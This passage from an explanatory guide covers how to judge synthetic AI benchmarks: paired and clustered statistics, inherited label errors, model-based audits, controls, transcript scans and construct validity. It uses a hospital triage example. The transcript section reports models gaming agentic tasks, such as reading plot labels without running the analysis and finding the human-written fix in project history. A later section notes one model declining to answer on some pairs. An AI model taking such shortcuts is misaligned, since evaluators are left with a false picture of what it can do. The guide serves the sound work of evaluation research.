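The other drops may still be real. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Drops of that size are hard to confirm with only 100 original problems, because the margin of error at 80% accuracy is about eight points. The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, since many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same problems.

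Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. An edit can therefore lower scores by making the arithmetic harder, even when the labels are correct and the model understands the problem.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who solves a problem once should solve it again when only the names change. On that view, any variation is informative. They accepted that their results were not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is also a good reason to compare each edited problem with its own original, which comparing two averages doesn't do.

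### Analysing pairs and clusters

Suppose the hospital tests a model on 400 triage notes, before and after adding a distractor.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 332 | 28 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 12 | 28 |

The score falls from 90% to 86%. If the hospital treated the two scores as coming from unrelated notes, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the drop might be due to chance.

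A paired analysis uses only the notes on which the result changed. With *c* losses (right before, wrong after) and *d* gains (wrong before, right after) among *n* notes, the drop is (*c* − *d*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*c* + *d* − (*c* − *d*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Here the drop is 16/400, or four points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.1. The interval is narrower because differences in difficulty between notes cancel out.

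This calculation treats the 400 notes as independent, but they may come from only eight templates with 50 notes each. Suppose two templates each lower accuracy by 16 points and the other six have no net effect. The average drop is still four points, but the interval calculated from the spread between the eight templates runs from about −2 to 10 points. The hospital can say that the model did worse with these eight templates, but not that it would do worse with others like them.

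Długosz and colleagues handled both issues with a mixed model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*v* + *u*ₜ.

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and *v* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. *u*ₜ lets each template have its own difficulty, and β₁ measures the effect of the change. To estimate the uncertainty in β₁, they repeated the analysis 2,000 times, each time drawing templates at random, allowing repeats, and keeping all the problems from a template together. The hospital could do the same, though its eight templates are too few for a reliable result. If it used each source note several times, it would also need to keep all versions of a note together.

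Adding more notes reduces sampling noise but not the effect of wrong labels, so with 40,000 notes and the same labelling faults, the hospital would estimate the wrong quantity very precisely.

### What to report

The hospital should report the result for all its notes and for the audited notes, along with the range that the remaining label errors allow. For a single score, *b* must lie between 0 and 1, so the accuracy on valid notes lies between

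(*s* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) and *s* / (1 − *e*),

with an upper limit of 100%. A score of 86% with 5% wrong labels means an accuracy between 85.3% and 90.5%.

The hospital can calculate the bounds on a drop by counting. If 5% of the 400 labels are wrong, correcting for them would remove 20 notes. The drop is smallest if all 20 are among the 28 losses, which leaves eight losses and 12 gains in 380 notes. It is largest if the 20 include all 12 gains and none of the losses.

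Suppose clinicians audit 200 of the notes, chosen at random, and find ten wrong labels. The 190 valid notes include eight losses and six gains. The hospital could then report four results.

| Notes | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 400, with the original labels | 4.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.1) |
| The 190 audited notes with correct labels | 1.1 points (95% interval −2.8 to 4.9) |
| All valid notes, if 5% of the labels are wrong | Between −1.1 and 7.4 points |
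| All valid notes, if 9% of the labels are wrong | Between −3.3 and 7.7 points |

The last row is cautious because ten wrong labels in a sample of 200 are compatible with an error rate of about 9%. The two intervals allow for sampling noise among independent notes, and the bounds in the last two rows allow only for wrong labels. Clustering by template would widen all the ranges.

These bounds are wide because they cover the worst case for where the wrong labels are. The hospital can narrow them with little work by having clinicians check all 40 notes on which the result changed, without telling them which were losses and which were gains. The other 360 don't contribute to the measured drop, but clinicians should still check a sample of them because they may include notes where the model should have changed its decision and didn't.

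## Judging whether a synthetic benchmark can be trusted

Most people who rely on a benchmark did not help make it. Suppose the hospital is choosing a triage model, and a vendor cites its model's score on a published set of edited notes. The set is a synthetic benchmark because people or programs wrote part of every item. The hospital has the paper and perhaps the data, and it can work through nine checks, starting with those that need only the paper's description of its methods.

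1. The paper gives a reason for each label. An expert can dispute "urgency depends on the patient's own condition". A paper that says only that it added irrelevant details has restated its assumption.
2. The source labels are correct, because an edit rarely repairs a wrong one. It is a bad sign if the paper names its source data but doesn't mention checking them.
3. The paper publishes a label validity rate, with a margin of error, the number of items checked and how the team chose them. The phrase "human-verified" without a number tells the hospital very little.
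4. The reviewers know the subject, and they judged each item before seeing its stored label or any model's answer. Approval by the people who wrote the edits is much weaker evidence.
5. The results appear separately for each template or type of edit. A single average can hide one bad template that caused the whole drop.
6. The same models also answered the unedited items, and items with a neutral edit of about the same length. If the neutral edit is missing, any extra sentence might have caused the drop.
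7. Some edits should change the answer. If none do, a model that ignores every added sentence gets full marks.
8. The evidence of realism fits the use claimed. A forecast of failures in clinics needs a comparison with clinic notes, and a few believable examples are not enough.
9. The items are public, ideally with the models' answers. The hospital's own clinicians can then label a random sample. A paper that prints only a handful of chosen examples doesn't allow this.

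### Errors inherited from the source

An edited item's label is no more reliable than its source label, unless the edit happens to make a wrong label correct. If 5% of the source labels are wrong and the edits invalidate 2% of the rest, about 7% of the edited items have wrong labels. The problem is widespread because benchmarks often reuse data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier ones.

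Vendrow and colleagues show how many errors a well-known source can contain. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table shows five of the fifteen.

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Removed | Relabelled | Share of models' errors due to the benchmark |
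|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| Navigate (puzzles generated by a program) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The paper's summary gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but these counts imply 9%. Both figures are minimums, because nobody read the questions on which every model's answer matched the benchmark's answer.

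In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight stalls. The answer is 176 if there are twenty stalls and 192 if there are ten. Models often give the intended answer to such questions anyway. The average model made 10.1 errors on GSM8K before a revision removed questions like this one and 5.2 after, so it must have given the stored answer to about four in five of the removed questions.

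Such questions are especially risky to edit. An added clause that mentions the ten stalls again could lead a model to switch from one reading to the other. The test would then record a failure caused by the edit, even though the question never had a single answer.

Earlier rounds of editing can also leave faults in the data. For SQuAD2.0, workers wrote questions that could not be answered from a passage. One worker replaced "is" with "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

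Checking a synthetic benchmark against its source data doesn't catch errors in the source. When Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates, they confirmed that each template reproduced the original answer. This check catches copying mistakes, but an error in a GSM8K answer would pass it and carry over to all 50 versions of the problem.

### Finding suspect labels from models' answers

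If a benchmark's makers publish each model's answer to each item, outsiders can look for wrong labels without solving every item. The audit by Land does this with item response theory. It assumes that the chance of a model giving the stored answer is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model gives the stored answer with probability *c*, often by guessing, and a very strong one does so with probability *d*.

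For a correctly labelled item, *d* should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, strong models give the true answer instead, so *d* should be close to 0. Land fits the curve to each item with *d* fixed at 1, then again with *d* fixed at 0. When *d* is 0, the curve falls from *c* towards zero as ability rises. An item is suspect if this falling curve fits the models' answers better.

Land applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, rather than human experts, judged the 200 most suspicious. It found that 95% of those with a clear answer were mislabelled, but it may make the same mistakes as the 114 models.

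The worst problems in the collection were in RM-Bench, where a language model inserted factual errors into chatbot answers and the answer without them is labeled as better. The method flagged 32% of the hardest chat items, although their makers described them as human-verified. Many RM-Bench pairs contain a very short correct answer and a detailed one with a mistake. Because the answers differ in detail as well as correctness, a reader could reasonably prefer the detailed one.

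A clean result from this method doesn't prove that the labels are good. The method flagged only five of about 1,300 multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K (0.4%), far below the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found in their sample. The multiple-choice format may resolve some ambiguities, but the method also can't detect faults that don't change strong models' answers.

The method can also raise false alarms. It flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions that Land treats as correctly labelled. On these six, weak models seem to guess, while strong ones converge on a tempting wrong option. A good distractor could produce the same pattern if only capable models know enough to be misled by it, so experts should read the flagged items before anyone deletes them.

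The method also needs many models. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% were mislabelled when all 114 models were used, but 71% were when only seven were used.

### Controls that isolate the edit

Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts a data set also report results on the original. The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes, as *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* shows. The study examined a method for improving a model's answers about images, in which the model answers a question about several harmlessly edited versions of an image and the method favours the answer that keeps recurring.

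On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, the method scored 86.2%, compared with 54.4% for an ordinary majority vote. The ordinary vote used only answers with written reasoning, while the new method added many short answers without it. With the same number of short answers about the unedited image, the score was 87.6%, so the edits did not contribute to the gain.

Neutral edits also work as controls for distractors. Suppose a model gets 90% of triage notes right, 87% after the addition of "The car park was nearly full this morning", and 82% after the addition of an equally long sentence about a sister's illness instead. The neutral sentence lowers accuracy by three percentage points, so only five of the eight points lost with the second sentence are due to its content. We should also check that the neutral sentence leaves the correct labels unchanged, though it should pass easily.

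The image study also cropped out the part of the picture that held the evidence. On TextVQA, the share of short answers that matched the model's chosen answer was 48 percentage points lower with these crops than with harmless ones. On MATH-Vision, a set of illustrated maths problems, the difference was under three points. Either the MATH-Vision crops missed the evidence, or the model gave the same answers without it. Under either explanation, a stable answer to these problems under harmless crops is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

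### Reading the transcripts

Some benchmarks let a model use tools over many steps, such as searching files and running programs. The record of those steps, called a transcript, can reveal faults that can't be seen in the final answer. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had language models scan transcripts for four faults: the model could find the answer without doing the task, a tool failed, a guess was likely to succeed, or the instructions left the answer's format unclear.

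The scans found problems in widely used tests, including three that a check of the answer key alone would have missed. In CORE-Bench, models rerun the code behind published research. In one task, the model had to run an analysis and report the labels in the final plot, but it read the labels in the plotting script and never ran the analysis. Another task rejected "light blue" because the stored answer was "blue". In SWE-bench Verified, some models found the human-written fix in the project's later history.

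Mohl and colleagues compared the scans with human judgements. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the transcripts that people judged vulnerable to guessing, but only 25% of those with an unclear answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the tool failures. These rates are uncertain because there were few confirmed faults. The scanners also raised many false alarms, including on almost every item in a hacking benchmark where models are supposed to look for hidden information.

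A clean scan is stronger evidence when the scanner detects a larger share of faults. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 120 clean transcripts can rule out a fault rate of 5% if the scanner catches half of all faults. If it catches only a quarter, the same calculation gives about 240. Scanning more transcripts will not reveal a fault that leaves no trace in them, such as a mistake in the scoring program.

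Even if a triage benchmark has no tools, the hospital can read the models' explanations for answers marked wrong. A model might write that the patient needs same-day care because metformin can build up in a dehydrated person. Clinicians can judge whether that argument is sound, even if it isn't how the model reached its answer. If it is sound, the label may be wrong, and so may other labels from the same template.

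### Whether the score measures the ability it names

*Construct validity* is how far a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

A test can have perfect labels and still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and its score would be the same either way.

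In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Rankings by BBQ's accuracy score correlated more with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

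Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. However, strong models do well on most tests, which raises many of the correlations between benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, does statistically control for general model strength.

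A triage test with distractors has a similar weakness. It is meant to measure whether a model can ignore irrelevant facts, but a model may fail because it doesn't know that a fact is irrelevant. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the other skills a test depends on. The hospital could ask the model whether a sister's prescription affects how soon a patient needs care. If the model answers correctly but still changes its triage decision, a lack of knowledge is less likely to explain the failure.

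A benchmark can reproduce the same score while consistently missing part of the ability it is meant to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a claim about an ability such as reasoning needs a theory of how that ability relates to others, with tests of those relations. For distractors, the drop in a model's score when they are added to one test should predict the drop on another test with different wording and scoring, and should predict it better than the model's medical knowledge does.

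### Matching the evidence to the claim

One good item is enough to show that a model *can* fail in a certain way, even if other labels in the test set are wrong. Experts need to confirm that item's label, and evaluators need to run the model several times with and without the edit.

Ranking models requires more items and a measure of uncertainty. Wrong labels affect every model's score, so their effects often partly cancel out when models are compared, unless one model's answers match more of the wrong labels than another's.

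A benchmark must also be realistic to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Its items must resemble those the model will receive, in realistic proportions, and its results should agree with a test on real cases. *Gold vs. Translation* describes research in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy was 71% on MedQA but 28% on cases from real health records. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may show a smaller gap, but a hospital can't assume so from an exam score.

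Safety is the hardest claim to certify because the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose the hospital would accept at most one dangerous decision in 1,000 notes. About 3,000 notes without a failure would support the claim that a model meets that limit. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to fail on about 30 of those notes, so clinicians would have to examine every apparent failure and some of the passes.

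Vendrow and colleagues propose "platinum" benchmarks, with labels clean enough for a reliable model to score 100%. Even a perfect score is little evidence of how a system will handle situations that the test leaves out, so certification also requires evidence from supervised use, and from deliberate attacks if anyone might have a reason to attack the system.

### Three benchmarks compared

The table applies the nine checks to three benchmarks: the maths problems with added clauses, the pairs of research proposals and the edited patient cases.

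| Check | GSM-NoOp | *Tampered ML* | MedPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the label | Only a general claim that the clauses don't matter | A written flaw for each pair | Sex-specific conditions removed before gender edits; weaker for summaries, which may hide facts |
| Source labels | Inherited from GSM8K | The original only has to be sounder than its copy | No answer key |
| Validity rate | None given | 86% (81% to 91%), from 210 pairs | None; readers often disagreed (kappa 0.2 to 0.4) |
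| Reviewers | None described for the added clauses | One per pair, with graduate training; told the intended flaw before the verdict | 36 medical students; none saw two versions of a case |
| Separate results | No | By type of flaw | By type of edit |
| Controls | Unedited problems, but no neutral clause | The original in each pair, but no harmless edits | Unedited cases, but no neutral edit |
| Edits that should change the answer | In related sets only | Every pair | None by design |
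| Realism | No claim about everyday use | Real-world frequency of the flaws unknown | Varies by type of edit |
| Released items | No | Some public, the rest on request | All 800, with models' and students' answers |

GSM-NoOp supports the claim that some models made a particular mistake, such as subtracting the small kiwis, but it can't show how often irrelevant facts mislead models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made related sets in which the extra clauses do change the answer, for example by lowering the price of a phone call after 25 minutes. Accuracy fell on those too, so part of the GSM-NoOp drop may come from the problems being longer.

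*Tampered ML* can distinguish models that are far apart in performance. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with about 43% for Opus 4.6. Faulty pairs couldn't explain this 35-point gap even if they made up 19% of the benchmark, the high end of the estimate. They could easily explain the small gap between Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which declined to answer at least once on 7.8% of pairs. Fable 5 scores 79.6%, ahead of Opus 5, if those pairs are excluded, but 73.5%, behind it, if refusals count as errors. Ebadian and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not a certification, and warn against reading its scores as estimates of harm in use.

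MedPerturb has no answer key, but all its cases are public. A hospital could therefore ask experienced clinicians to agree on answers for a sample of cases, then score the published recommendations against those answers.
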